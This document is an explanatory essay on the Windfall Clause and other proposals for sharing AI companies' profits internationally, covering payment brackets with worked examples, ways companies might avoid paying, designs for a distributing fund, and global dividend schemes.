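# The Windfall Clause and other proposals for sharing AI profits across countries

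## What the Windfall Clause is and the problem it answers

The Windfall Clause is a proposed contract in which a company that develops artificial intelligence promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous relative to the world economy. Until then, the company owes little or nothing. The worry is that a few companies, or only one, could someday earn so much from AI that ordinary taxes and charity would leave most of the world's people with very little of the gain.

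*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of the proposal, and its terms are still used. The report came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University. The company that signs, called the signatory, pays the other party to the contract, called the distributor, which spends the money for the general benefit or passes it on. The duty to pay depends on the company's profits relative to gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. Windfall profits are one company's profits in a year, before income tax, when they reach at least about 1% of GWP. The share owed rises with profits, and small payments begin somewhat below that threshold.

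*The Windfall Clause* found no company in history that had crossed the profit threshold. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06% of GWP that year and would have needed about seventeen times as much. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, estimates that even the most profitable company falls several hundred billion dollars short. Profits on that scale would probably require transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The threshold is a percentage of GWP rather than a dollar amount because AI could make the world economy many times larger, and a profit that looks absurdly large today might then look modest.

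### Where the idea came from

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "windfall clause" in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people. He proposed a norm that such machines should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. He thought a company could accept this norm and still make money by adopting a windfall clause. Shareholders would keep all profits up to some very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and everything above it would go to humanity at large. Signing would cost a company almost nothing, because hardly any company expects to reach such a ceiling. Bostrom suggested that states might similarly agree to share out the excess if one country's output ever passed, say, 90% of the world's.

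For some years nobody did much with this idea. Cullen O'Keefe, lead author of the 2020 report, explained why in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020). Researchers at Bostrom's institute liked the idea but doubted that it was legal, since company directors must act in the company's interest and this looked like giving away the shareholders' money. O'Keefe studied the legal question as an intern in the summer of 2018 and concluded that a company could lawfully sign such a clause. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a conference paper, outlined the idea, and the full report followed in January 2020. By then O'Keefe worked at OpenAI, which had helped to fund the research and was an obvious candidate to sign.

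The Windfall Clause report is more tentative than its reputation suggests. It describes windfall profits as unlikely, though not implausible, and is "not very confident that, all things considered, [the Clause] ought to be adopted". It offers the Clause for debate, also supports taxes and other public measures, and says the Clause would be far from sufficient by itself.

### The reasons for it

One worry is that AI could put people out of work permanently. Earlier machines destroyed jobs, but people found new ones because there was always some work that machines could not do. O'Keefe and colleagues consider what happens if no such work is left. Economists analyze this using the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily firms can swap human work for automated work. If it is below 1, the two kinds of work complement each other, and wages rise as automation spreads. If it is above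 1, firms can readily replace people with machines, and the share of income that goes to wages falls. At the extreme, people become unemployable through no fault of their own, and retraining doesn't help.

Experts disagree about whether this will happen, and the report claims only that the chance is too large to ignore. Preparing for such profits costs little if they never arrive, because a signatory owes little unless they do. The report concedes that mass unemployment could also arrive without any one company earning 1% of GWP, in which case the Clause would pay out little or nothing.

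Profits could also become concentrated among a few people even if most people keep their jobs. Automation tends to move income from workers to owners, and relatively few people own much. AI may also favour very large companies, since software costs little to copy and skills a system learns in one field may transfer to others, which rewards companies that work in many fields. According to the report, though, skills might not transfer well, leaving each industry with its own monopoly, or better algorithms might need less data, reducing the leaders' advantage. If profits do become concentrated, there are long-standing arguments for sharing them: an extra dollar helps a poor person more than a rich one, and great wealth buys political influence.

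In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) expect rapid change during the transition to advanced AI to strain existing agreements and push governments into hurried laws. They think the danger is greater between countries, where institutions are weaker and new ones can take decades to build. Dafoe and Flynn also co-wrote the Windfall Clause report. A guaranteed share of the gains would act as insurance for people who lose their work. It might also calm governments that fear their industries will move abroad and leave them with nothing in return. O'Keefe called this last point a hypothesis, and it is the weakest of the three, because money that may arrive in an improbable future gives a government little reason to stay calm today.

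The report adds that a binding promise would give outsiders something to check. Many AI companies say they work for the good of humanity, and a contract would show which of them are willing to be held to that.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who wins

The most distinctive argument for the Clause is about timing. The philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing whether they would be rich or poor in it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that something like this veil exists with advanced AI, because nobody knows who will build it, or where, or when. Each additional dollar is worth less to the person who gets it, so most people should prefer a certain share to a small chance of the whole amount. People insure their houses for much the same reason. Bostrom and colleagues draw a parallel with power. Most people would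 rather be sure of controlling one life, their own, than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none, even though the average is one life either way.

This works only while companies don't know whether they will earn a windfall. A company that already sees one coming doesn't need the insurance and has a great deal to lose by signing. The report gives an example, in 2010 dollars, of a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of reaching windfall profits by 2060, after which it would owe about $488 billion every year. Discounted at 10% a year, those payments would be worth about $65 billion in 2019 if they were certain to fall due. At a 1% chance, the expected cost of the promise is about $650 million. At a 50% chance, it is more than $32 billion.

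The law also makes it easier to sign early. Directors can defend a generous promise when its expected cost is small, but they would struggle to defend giving away a fortune the company could already foresee. O'Keefe therefore told the Future of Life Institute that, if expectations about when advanced AI will arrive don't change, each passing year makes signing more expensive and so less likely.

Rival AI companies may be unsure which of them will win, but most governments have a clearer idea of where they stand. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing the use of AI, notes that the advanced chips and nearly all the leading AI companies are in a few rich countries, and a government without either can be fairly sure that the windfall will go elsewhere. That weakens the case for sharing as insurance where the stakes are highest. The insurance argument gives the likely winners a reason to share with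 each other, but no selfish reason to include a country that has nothing to contribute.

Bostrom and colleagues make two other arguments for that, both of them moral and neither dependent on a veil of ignorance. The first is that if advanced AI could end in catastrophe, a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of it bears part of the danger, so fairness requires that she get part of the benefit. The second is that sharing would be easy in a much richer world. They calculate that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of it would be enough to pay every person alive $40,000 a year. A state that rich could be generous at so little cost that the difference between giving 0.1% and 1% of its output might hardly matter, as long as it gave something.

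### Why the problem crosses borders

The obvious alternative to all this is a tax. But a tax needs a tax authority, and the one that matters belongs to the company's home state, the country whose law and tax collectors govern it. For the leading AI companies, that in practice means the United States or China. O’Keefe and colleagues expect a national tax on windfall profits to benefit overwhelmingly the citizens of the country that levies it. Other countries would have to find their own way to tax the gains, and many could not. This matters most for the Global Majority, a name for the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean, the Middle East and the Pacific, where most people live. (China belongs to that group by geography, but as a home state its position is quite different.)

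American politics in 2026 fits the expectation so far. In July President Trump hinted at a "contribution" from AI companies, with possible payments or benefits for Americans (Chow 2026, *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation*). In October Elon Musk promised every child in America a share in SpaceX (Cellini 2026, *A Share of the Rent*).

A home state may have the power to keep the money, but others may also have a good claim to it. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) lists some of the others, spread over many countries, who may have helped create the value: workers and users, people whose writing and data went into the systems, public research, and suppliers of energy and raw materials. The paper treats this as an ethical premise without trying to prove it, and leaves open how large anyone's share should be.

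Poorer countries could also lose an export advantage they already have. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) describes the usual historical route to faster growth, in which a country industrialises and exports goods in which it has a comparative advantage. For many poor countries, that advantage has been cheap labour. The 2020 report quotes the economist Dani Rodrik on two reasons this route is becoming harder. New technologies favour skilled work, which makes low wages less of an advantage, and global production chains make it harder to replace machines and other inputs with unskilled workers. Rodrik was writing in 2018 about technology in general, but AI could strengthen both trends. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned in 2021 that AI may reverse development strategies based on cheap labour, a warning that *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*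 (2026) repeats.

Job losses can also spread through trade. If people in rich countries lose their jobs first, they buy less from poor countries, and employment falls there too.

It is uncertain how soon these effects will appear. The same 2026 paper cites estimates that poorer countries may be less exposed to automation in the near term, though they also have less of the infrastructure needed to gain from AI. Some researchers cited in the report expect stagnant wages and a loss of industry in developing countries rather than mass unemployment. Even under that milder forecast, a national tax would leave some of the people affected without support. The US government could tax an American company to support Americans who lost jobs to its software, but it would have no duty to help someone in Dhaka who would have worked in a factory that never opened.

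### Three answers

There are three broad positions on this problem. The first is that companies should bind themselves by contract to share their profits. A private contract needs no parliamentary majority and can send money across a border, which is the main attraction of the Windfall Clause. The closest recent example is a looser commitment. In October 2026 Anthropic said that it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund if its stockholders approved, but Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, found that it was still unclear how such plans would work and who would choose the beneficiaries.

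The second position is that states should take the money by taxing AI companies or owning part of them. A bill from US senator Bernie Sanders would do both by making the largest AI companies pay a tax in stock.

The third is that countries need AI itself more than they need money from the companies that sell it. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) holds that everyone very likely has a claim to benefit from advanced technologies, and lists transferring technology directly and sharing financial returns among the ways to meet that claim.

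## How much a company would owe

The windfall function sets how much a signatory owes at each level of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues offer one version as a proof of concept and think the ideal one might look very different. Before presenting it, they list six things any such function should do.

### Six requirements

The rule should be transparent, so outsiders can easily work out what a company owes and whether it has paid. Clear terms prevent costly disputes, and courts enforce them more readily. They also protect the company from accusations that it made an empty promise. The payment should be scale-sensitive, which is why the Clause measures profits against gross world product (GWP). It should also be large enough to seriously address lost jobs and inequality.

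A signatory should also make small payments before its profits reach the windfall level. The company gets used to paying, the distributor has a reason to set up its procedures, and people can argue about how to spend the money while the sums are small. A company that has paid for several years will also find it hard to argue in court that it never meant to bind itself. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that early payments may make it harder to find signatories.

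Incentive alignment means a signatory always keeps more when it earns more. If the payment jumped at some level of profit, a company near that level would have a reason to stay just below it, perhaps by buying equipment it didn't need. Competitiveness means signatories can compete with rivals that never signed. Otherwise the Clause would help the companies least willing to share. A signatory also needs money to reinvest, because a company that produces a large part of the world's output could slow growth everywhere if it invested less.

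Adequacy and competitiveness conflict because a higher rate raises more money but weakens signatories against their rivals. Under the illustrative function, a company therefore owes very little until it is so large that it has few rivals that threaten it.

### The brackets

The function works like a progressive income tax. In the table, *p* is a company's annual profits as a percentage of GWP.

| Profits (*p*), % of GWP | Rate on each extra dollar | Total payment, % of GWP |
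|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1% | 0.01 × (*p* − 0.1) |
| 1 to 10 | 20% | 0.009 + 0.20 × (*p* − 1) |
| Above 10 | 50% | 1.809 + 0.50 × (*p* − 10) |

A company with profits equal to 2% of gross world product (GWP) would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of GWP. It would owe 1% of the next 0.9%, or 0.009% of GWP, and 20% of the remaining 1%, or 0.2% of GWP. The total is 0.209% of GWP, about a tenth of the company's profits.

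This company's marginal rate, the rate on its next dollar of profit, is 20%, while its average rate, the whole payment divided by the whole profit, is about 10%. The average rate is 0.9% for a company exactly at the windfall threshold and about 18% for one earning 10% of GWP. Above that, it approaches 50% but never reaches it. The marginal rate jumps from 1% to 20% at the threshold, but the payment doesn't jump, because the higher rate applies only to profits above the threshold. A company that earns $1 billion more than the threshold pays $200 million of that billion and keeps the other $800 million, before tax.

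O'Keefe and colleagues chose rates that would look familiar. A typical company in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms, gives away about 1% of its pre-tax earnings, and 20% is slightly below the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%. They doubt that any company will ever reach the top bracket, because a company with a 20% profit margin would need revenue equal to half of GWP. The only company they found in the 1% bracket was Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, whose 2018 profits of about $111 billion were 0.129% of GWP. If it had signed the clause, it would have owed roughly $250 million.

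The annual bill of about $488 billion mentioned earlier is for a company that earns $5 trillion from AI in 2060, when GWP is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company owes nothing on its first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, or about a tenth of the US federal budget in 2019.

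The amount owed depends heavily on the GWP figure, which comes from a forecast that may not allow for advanced AI. If AI doubled the world economy of 2060 to $536 trillion, the same $5 trillion would be about 0.93% of GWP, just under the threshold. The company would then owe $44.64 billion, less than a tenth of what it would owe under the original forecast. Scale-sensitivity is meant to have this effect, and a world twice as rich may well need the money less. But GWP doesn't measure how the extra output is distributed. If most of it went to the owners of other companies, people without work would need as much help as before and get far less.

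### One giant or several

The brackets apply to each company separately, so the total owed also depends on how profits are divided among companies. One company earning 4.5% of GWP owes 0.009% plus 20% of 3.5%, or 0.709% of GWP. Five companies earning 0.9% each have the same total profit, but each owes 1% of 0.8%, so together they owe 0.04% of GWP, about one-eighteenth as much.

This is partly reasonable, because the Clause was meant to address extreme concentration, and five companies are less of a threat to everyone else than one. But the shareholders of the five are collectively just as rich as the shareholders of the one, and a person replaced by software is no better off because several companies made it rather than one.

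*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models taxes on AI profits rather than voluntary payments, but its results suggest two further weaknesses in the Clause. It finds that the best tax depends on how productive AI is and on whether AI companies compete. In the model, competition raises output and leaves more to redistribute, so every worker ends up better off with redistribution than under monopoly. However, the Clause would collect least when companies compete. The model also implies that early in the transition to AI, profits are too small for a profit tax to cover the need, so governments must also tax workers whose skills complement AI. The Clause would fall even further short in this period, because it starts to charge substantial rates much later than an ordinary profit tax does.

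Lower thresholds would raise more money. If every threshold in the table were a tenth as high, the five companies would together owe about 0.8% of GWP instead of 0.04%. Signing would also cost more, because a company is much more likely to earn 0.1% of GWP, as Aramco already has, than 1%.

### Other things to measure

The function could use something other than profit, which raises the usual problem of choosing a tax base. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that the authority has to be able to measure the base and that companies will adapt to whatever it picks. In their example, a tax on the electricity data centers use rewards saving power, while a tax on the electrical capacity they reserve rewards steady demand.

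O'Keefe and colleagues consider market value, the total price of a company's shares, an especially promising measure. Managers can't easily push it down without angering their shareholders. It also reflects the profits that investors expect later, so a company that spends all its income on growth would still owe something. But a company could face a huge bill in a year when it made no profit.

The payment could also be based on revenue. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which draws lessons for British tax policy, finds that an ordinary corporate tax would reach almost none of the gains from AI. Businesses that use AI pay out the gains as licence fees, which they deduct from their taxable profits, while competition eliminates what they earn on their own machines. The paper recommends a levy on AI revenue because revenue is harder to shift than profit. The Clause would avoid the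 licence-fee problem if the company that collects the fees had signed it, since the fees are part of that company's profit. A payment based on revenue would also fall on companies with high costs and thin margins, which might be struggling to keep up with rivals that hadn't signed.

The rates could also depend on a company's prospects when it signs. A company with a better chance of a windfall would agree to lower rates, so that the expected cost is similar for every signatory. That seems fair to the companies and might persuade the leading ones to sign, but the companies most likely to earn a windfall would pay the lowest rates.

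### Shares instead of cash

A company could pay in shares. Once its profits or market value passed a set level, it would create new shares and give them to the distributor. If it had 900 shares and created 100 more, the distributor would own a tenth of the company and receive a tenth of all later dividends. The company could arrange this in advance by giving the distributor a contingent convertible bond, which would turn into shares only if the company reached windfall profits.

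Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors who hand over control of a company generally have to seek the best price for it. A bond that could give the distributor a majority of the votes might trigger that duty. O'Keefe and colleagues would avoid the problem with a minority stake or with nonvoting shares, which would give the public money from the company but no say in what it did.

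The Windfall Clause report favours payment in shares mainly because new investors would rather put money into a company that hasn't promised away part of the profits it would make in the best case. It suggests that a signatory paying in shares could also sell new preferred shares, whose holders would have a claim on windfall profits ahead of the distributor.

Paying in shares rather than cash changes little by itself, because a company can turn one into the other. If it owes $1 billion in cash, it can raise the money by selling new shares, and if it has to issue new shares, it can spend cash on buying others back. Its owners bear the cost either way. Exempting later investors would protect them but weaken the Clause. If a start-up signed when it had 100 shares and later sold 300 exempt ones, only a quarter of its profits would still be covered, and the top rate of 50% would really be 12.5%.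 Any AI company that raises money repeatedly could reduce the fraction of its profits covered to almost nothing without breaking its promise.

Another design would cap the total payout on each share, much as OpenAI capped its first investors' returns, and send everything above the cap to the distributor. This would directly limit how rich a few people could become. But shareholders who reached the cap would receive no further dividends, so they would seem to have little reason to care whether the company earned more.

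### Allowing for taxes

The illustrative function applies to profits before income tax and makes no allowance for the tax. On each dollar of profit above 1% of GWP, an American signatory would owe 20 cents under the Clause. It would owe another 21 cents in federal tax if it couldn't deduct the payment, or about 17 cents if it could. US law lets companies deduct charitable gifts only up to 10% of taxable income. If the law treated payments under the Clause as gifts, a company would pass that limit with these brackets once its profits reached around 1.9% of GWP, and would then pay tax on some of the money it had given away.

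In their earlier conference paper, O'Keefe and colleagues suggested reducing a signatory's payment if that payment and its taxes together exceeded a reasonable limit. The full report, more cautiously, would let a well-designed and broadly legitimate global tax replace the Clause, but not a badly designed national one. Since nobody can write that distinction into a contract decades ahead, the report proposes letting signatories apply to an independent body for relief. The caution makes sense because if any tax reduced the payment, a home state could take money meant for the rest of the world by raising its tax rate.

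### Making the profits disappear

These amounts assume that a company reports its real profits. In *Jan Leike* (Cullen, 2022), Cullen O'Keefe published a critique written two years earlier by the AI safety researcher Jan Leike. Leike imagined a signatory with $11 trillion in annual profits and argued that it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the Clause for that year alone. The $10 trillion figure fits Bostrom's original ceiling of a trillion dollars. With GWP at $268 trillion, the illustrative brackets would charge this company about $1.7 trillion. Avoiding that charge would still justify a very thorough search for loopholes in a contract drafted long before on a tiny fraction of the budget.

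A company that signs the Clause could try to avoid paying by booking its profits in a related company that hasn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the Clause should bind the parent company and count the worldwide profits of all its subsidiaries. Companies already have to include majority-owned subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts, which treat the whole group as one business. This answer is fairly strong, because many tax dodges work only because tax depends on where a company earns its profits or when it brings them home, and a contract can count profits regardless of either. But the company at the top of the group has to sign, since a subsidiary doesn't control its parent.

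A company might instead pay its profits out to shareholders before the distributor could claim them. Delaware law allows dividends only out of surplus, roughly what remains after a company subtracts its debts and its stated capital from its assets. A binding Clause payment would count as a debt and so reduce the surplus. A rarely used exception, the nimble dividend, lets a company without a surplus pay dividends out of recent profits. The report proposes that the contract require the company to pay the distributor first.

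A subtler way to avoid paying is to sell the AI business to a company that hasn't signed. Suppose the business will bring in profits worth $30 trillion today, of which the Clause will take two-thirds and the shareholders will keep $10 trillion. (The report uses two-thirds as an illustration; its own brackets never take more than half.) A buyer offers $20 trillion, twice what the shareholders would keep. But the sale price counts as profit, so the Clause takes two-thirds of it and leaves them with about $6.7 trillion. The shareholders gain only if the price is above $30 trillion, in which case the distributor also gains.

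The argument works if the Clause takes the same share of the sale as it would have taken of the profits, but with annual brackets it might not. A company with no other profits that sold a business for 4.5% of GWP would owe 0.709% of GWP if it sold the business all at once, but 0.04% in total if it sold it in five equal pieces over five years. It could also make the AI business a separate company and give the shares to its own shareholders, leaving no sale price to count. The contract would need to add related sales together and bind any company that took over the business.

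A company could also owe less by changing when it reports profit. A signatory that earns 2% of GWP one year and nothing the next owes 0.209% of GWP, while one that earns 1% in both years owes 0.018%. Any company above the threshold therefore has a reason to move profit into years when it earns less, most simply by spending more now. Each dollar it spends on research instead of reporting as profit saves it 20 cents, and it still owns whatever the research produces. The report's answers about subsidiaries, dividends and sales don't address this, and a ban on reinvestment would undermine the requirement that signatories stay competitive.

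Anna Yelizarova is a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, a project to share the wealth from AI through a global fund. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova calls profits "pliable" and argues that the original Clause is probably insufficient, because companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits to put off reaching the threshold indefinitely. O'Keefe replied to Leike by suggesting protections that lenders use, such as rules on how a company keeps its accounts and where it is based, and ideally turning the promise into a security, a financial asset like a bond or a share.

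Shares are harder for a company to get around than a promise of profits, because a distributor that owns part of the company also owns part of whatever it reinvests. Yelizarova sees timing as the difficulty, since the public has to get its shares before anyone knows whether the money will end up with AI developers, chipmakers, cloud providers or ordinary companies that quietly automate their work. A convertible bond would delay the transfer until a windfall came, but if the trigger were reported profit, a company could prevent conversion by keeping its reported profits low. A trigger based on market value would be harder to avoid.

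## Who would receive the money and who would decide

O'Keefe and colleagues expected much of the negotiation over any Windfall Clause to be about the design of the distributor, the body that would receive companies' payments and give them out. They offered four tests and three rough designs, but didn't commit to any of the designs.

### Four tests for a distributor

A distributor should be effective, which could mean doing as much good as possible with each dollar or, more narrowly, something like repairing the harm AI does. A malaria programme in a country with almost no automation serves the broader aim well, but it doesn't help a call-centre worker in Manila who has lost her job to AI.

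Accountability means the people in charge can't favour their own country or their friends. The distributor could publish written reasons for its main decisions, require two people to approve every payment and reward staff who expose mismanagement. Its managers could also have a legal duty to act in the interests of the people they serve.

The money is for everyone, so for the distributor to be legitimate, people everywhere need some voice in how it spends the money. They could elect some of its managers or have the right to challenge the managers in court. Companies also have to be willing to sign the clause, so the distributor might publicly praise those that do or give them some say in the spending.

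The aims for distributing the money conflict. O'Keefe and colleagues want the Clause partly as a check on powerful actors who would otherwise decide where the profits go, but a signatory that helps decide how the money is spent is one of those actors. The most effective charities work mainly in the poorest countries, and if they receive all the money, people elsewhere may object to getting nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest promising every country some money each year, perhaps in proportion to its population, which would win support but do less good. Giving governments a role lets them represent their citizens, but also makes it easier for them to direct the money to their own countries.

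### Three designs

Experts would decide how to spend the money in the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund. The company would pay the fund automatically, and the fund's managers, specialists in fields such as public health, economics and psychology, would give grants to the most cost-effective projects with good evidence behind them. The main reason to pay experts to choose is that well-chosen projects can do more good per dollar than handing out cash. O'Keefe and colleagues cite GiveWell, a charity evaluator, which found this to be true of deworming and malaria prevention. The company would get its name on successful projects, and the fund could require grantees to publicise the connection.

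The Windfall Trust would give the money to everyone. In a trust, trustees hold property on behalf of other people, called beneficiaries, and here every living person (or perhaps every adult) would be an equal beneficiary. The trustees could pay the money out or invest some of it for later generations. Equal shares would spare them most of the difficult choices. But people who each receive a little cash are unlikely to pool it for medical research or clean air, and people harmed by AI would get no more than anyone else.

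The trust could also offer to buy the company or its assets at an attractive price, perhaps with the consent of most beneficiaries. O'Keefe and colleagues see this as an advantage because investors would get back some of what the company had promised to give away. It looks less attractive for the beneficiaries, since a generous price would return their money to the shareholders. The report leaves open whether the law would treat such a trust as a charity and how anyone would run a trust for billions of people.

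The AI for Good Fund would use AI to pursue the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which governments have already agreed on and which cover poverty, health, the environment and other matters. The company would pay an oversight body, which might include governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives. It would divide the money among "pods", each responsible for one field, such as health or infrastructure, and could split or close pods as needs change. The pods would hire researchers, collect data and buy computing power. One pod might pay people who have lost their jobs to study or to work in their communities.

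A signatory could settle part of its debt to this third fund by donating AI services that a pod had asked for. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that this is economically the same as the pod buying the services from the company, a purchase they think the public would dislike. Pricing the donations is also a problem, because serving an extra user costs a software company little, and a signatory credited at list price would clear a large debt at little expense.

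### Keeping one government from taking the money

Any country that hosts a fund this large will be tempted to take control of it. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore recruit managers from several countries and have them live in several countries, ideally ones that respect contracts, can defend themselves and are unlikely to act together. Managers couldn't approve grants that mainly benefit their own country or the one they live in. A cap on what any one country or grant could receive would prevent a government that corrupted one manager from emptying the fund. A large majority of the other managers could lift the cap in an emergency.

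The Windfall Trust could consist of several trusts in different countries. If a government seized one, the money would go to the others, and a new trust could replace the seized one. But somebody would have to decide whether a government controlled a trust, and a government that wanted the money would try to influence that decision.

Anonymous voting on grants has a similar drawback. It hides a manager's vote from a government that has bribed the manager, but also from the public.

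American law gives outsiders little power over a charity. Usually only a state's attorney general can sue its managers for misusing money, and attorneys general have little reason to. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow a remedy from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, in which the charity's charter gives an outside party, called a contract plaintiff, the right to monitor the managers and sue them. This would help if the managers ignored the fund's purpose, but not if someone thought the purpose itself was wrong. All these protections start only once the money has reached the distributor, so they don't help if the company's home country stops it from sending the money.

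### Dividing $488 billion

O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether to split the money equally among states, split it equally among people, or give poorer states more or pay them sooner, but they don't work through the answers. Their example of a company that owes about $488 billion a year from 2060 shows how much these options differ.

| Rule | Recipients | Each receives per year (2010 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
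| Equal shares per person | About 10 billion people | About $49 |
| Only the poorest | About 800 million people | About $610 |
| Equal shares per country | 193 UN member states | About $2.5 billion |

Equal shares per person give everyone the same claim, regardless of their needs or how AI has affected them. The rule is simple and hard to corrupt, but a payment of $49 a year, about 13 cents a day, wouldn't replace a wage anywhere, and most people in rich countries would hardly notice it.

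Paying only the poorest assumes that people are entitled to the money because they need it, and would probably leave the call-centre worker in Manila with nothing. A speaker in *Why UBI won't save us from AI and what might*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that 800 million people now live in extreme poverty and cites estimates that lifting them all out of it would cost less than $300 billion, or at most $375 each. On those figures, one year's payment from one company would be more than enough if the distributor could find the right people and there were no more of them in 2060 than there are today.

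Giving every country an equal share would treat states as equals, as voting in the UN General Assembly does. Tuvalu, with around 10,000 people, would receive roughly $250,000 per resident, and India less than $2. That is hard to defend as a way of sharing money. But small states outnumber large ones, so a distributor that gave each government one vote might well move towards equal shares.

A distributor could also combine rules, as O'Keefe and colleagues do when they suggest promising something to every country. If it divided half the money equally among everyone and gave the other half to the poorest, each of the 800 million poorest people would receive about $330 instead of $610, a loss of nearly half. Everyone else would get $24, about the price of a meal or two.

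The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes a 2026 survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries about a possible global AI fund. About 64% wanted the fund to start with the poorest regions even if AI hadn't caused their poverty, and 55% would rather give more to fewer people in real need than spread a limited budget thinly. The respondents all had reliable internet access and two-thirds were under 35, so the survey probably missed most of the people who would gain from giving priority to the poorest.

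### The case for a global dividend

One of the three designs became a real project. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes how the institute began planning a fund that would belong to all of humanity, pay the most vulnerable first and eventually guarantee everyone a minimum income. In late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit. Anna Yelizarova's early plan, in the Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, considered several legal forms, including a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust and a waqf (a perpetual trust under Islamic law). She expected a prototype to take a year and anything more sophisticated to take more than five years. Other donors could use the same structure to pay a basic income even if no windfall ever came.

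Yelizarova has since argued for a global dividend, a regular payment to every person. Yelizarova doesn't regard this payment as charity, because AI companies build on public data, shared infrastructure and centuries of accumulated knowledge. Yelizarova suggests trading the broad copyright exemptions that AI companies want for the living income that the rest of society wants.

The survey gives this argument some support. When asked why people should share in AI's benefits, 46% of respondents chose AI's basis in shared human knowledge, 32% chose compensation for lost jobs, and only 13% chose payment for the use of their personal data. But if everyone has inherited the same knowledge, everyone should get the same amount, whereas Yelizarova would begin with the poorest communities. That plan is consistent with the argument only if the dividend eventually reaches everyone, and at $49 a person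 it might not expand beyond the poorest communities for a very long time.

That is one reason Yelizarova doesn't want to rely on the Windfall Clause. Profits are easy to hide, and the Clause binds only AI developers, though other companies may end up with much of the gain. Yelizarova considers adding public shareholdings and taxes that governments would pass on to an international fund. AI developers could also withhold their best models from large companies that automate many jobs unless those companies pay into the fund. Yelizarova calls this idea fragile, which seems right, since each developer would have to turn away its best customers while trusting its rivals to do the same.

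How secure a dividend is depends on the law behind it, as two American examples show. Alaska usually pays each resident between $1,000 and $2,000 a year from its oil revenue. According to Yelizarova, residents don't own any part of the fund, and the state can reduce or suspend the payment when its budget is in trouble. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from a fund built on casino revenue. Tribal law protects these payments and gives members a legal right to them, and children's shares stay in trust until they are adults. A global dividend would need protection more like the Cherokee kind, but that protection relies on a government that can pass the law and answers to the people who receive the money, and no such government exists for the whole world.

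Giving people shares can also fail to protect them. After the Soviet Union fell, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many needed cash and knew little about markets, so they sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few buyers became very rich. Yelizarova thinks Czechoslovakia did better with a similar scheme because its economy was steadier and its government explained the vouchers to the public. A global fund could avoid the problem by paying out only income or by forbidding people to sell their shares, though a person in urgent need might reasonably resent that.

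The Windfall Trust seems to have put the fund aside. *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the trust as a "policy accelerator" that prepares governments for the economic effects of AI. The trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* collects proposals for governments and offers help with national plans. According to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*, Partnership on AI and the trust brought 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international bodies to Washington in July 2026 to work through different futures. This work may be useful, but the Clause still lacks the global distributor that the project set out to build.

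Some of the Windfall Trust's money now comes from OpenAI, a possible signatory. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 projects, including the Trust's network of working groups, which has a new group on international coordination. The grants are small, totaling $1 million in cash plus credits for using OpenAI's models, and OpenAI calls the recipients independent. This is a fairly ordinary conflict of interest for a research group. It would be far more serious for a distributor of the windfall, which might one day have to sue OpenAI for hundreds of billions of dollars.

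### Paying countries instead of people

A much larger plan would send the money to governments. *Global Justice Report* (2026), by Chancel, Dietrich and colleagues at the World Inequality Lab in Paris, proposes a Global Justice Fund to help poorer countries catch up with richer ones and to limit global warming. The plan concerns wealth in general rather than AI. According to *How to Get There*, the Global Justice Project's chapter on the fund, new global taxes on roughly the richest 1% of people would first build up a World Sovereign Fund, which would own about a tenth of the world's capital by 2035. The returns on its investments would then gradually replace the taxes.

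The fund would pay each government a "country dividend", set at the same amount per resident everywhere. At its peak, around 2030 to 2040, this would be about €1,900 per person a year. The same amount is a larger share of GDP where incomes are low, so over the century the dividend would average 8.8% of GDP in Sub-Saharan Africa and 2.2% in North America and Oceania. Governments would have to spend it on education, health and climate investment. They could choose their own methods, but they would have to meet targets for emissions, schooling, health and inequality.

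Paying governments makes sense if people most lack things they can't buy alone, such as a school system, which nobody can start with $49. The Global Justice Project estimates that spending on education and health returns 15 to 20% a year or more in poor countries. It argues that private investors stay away because they can't own the people who become educated and healthy as a result.

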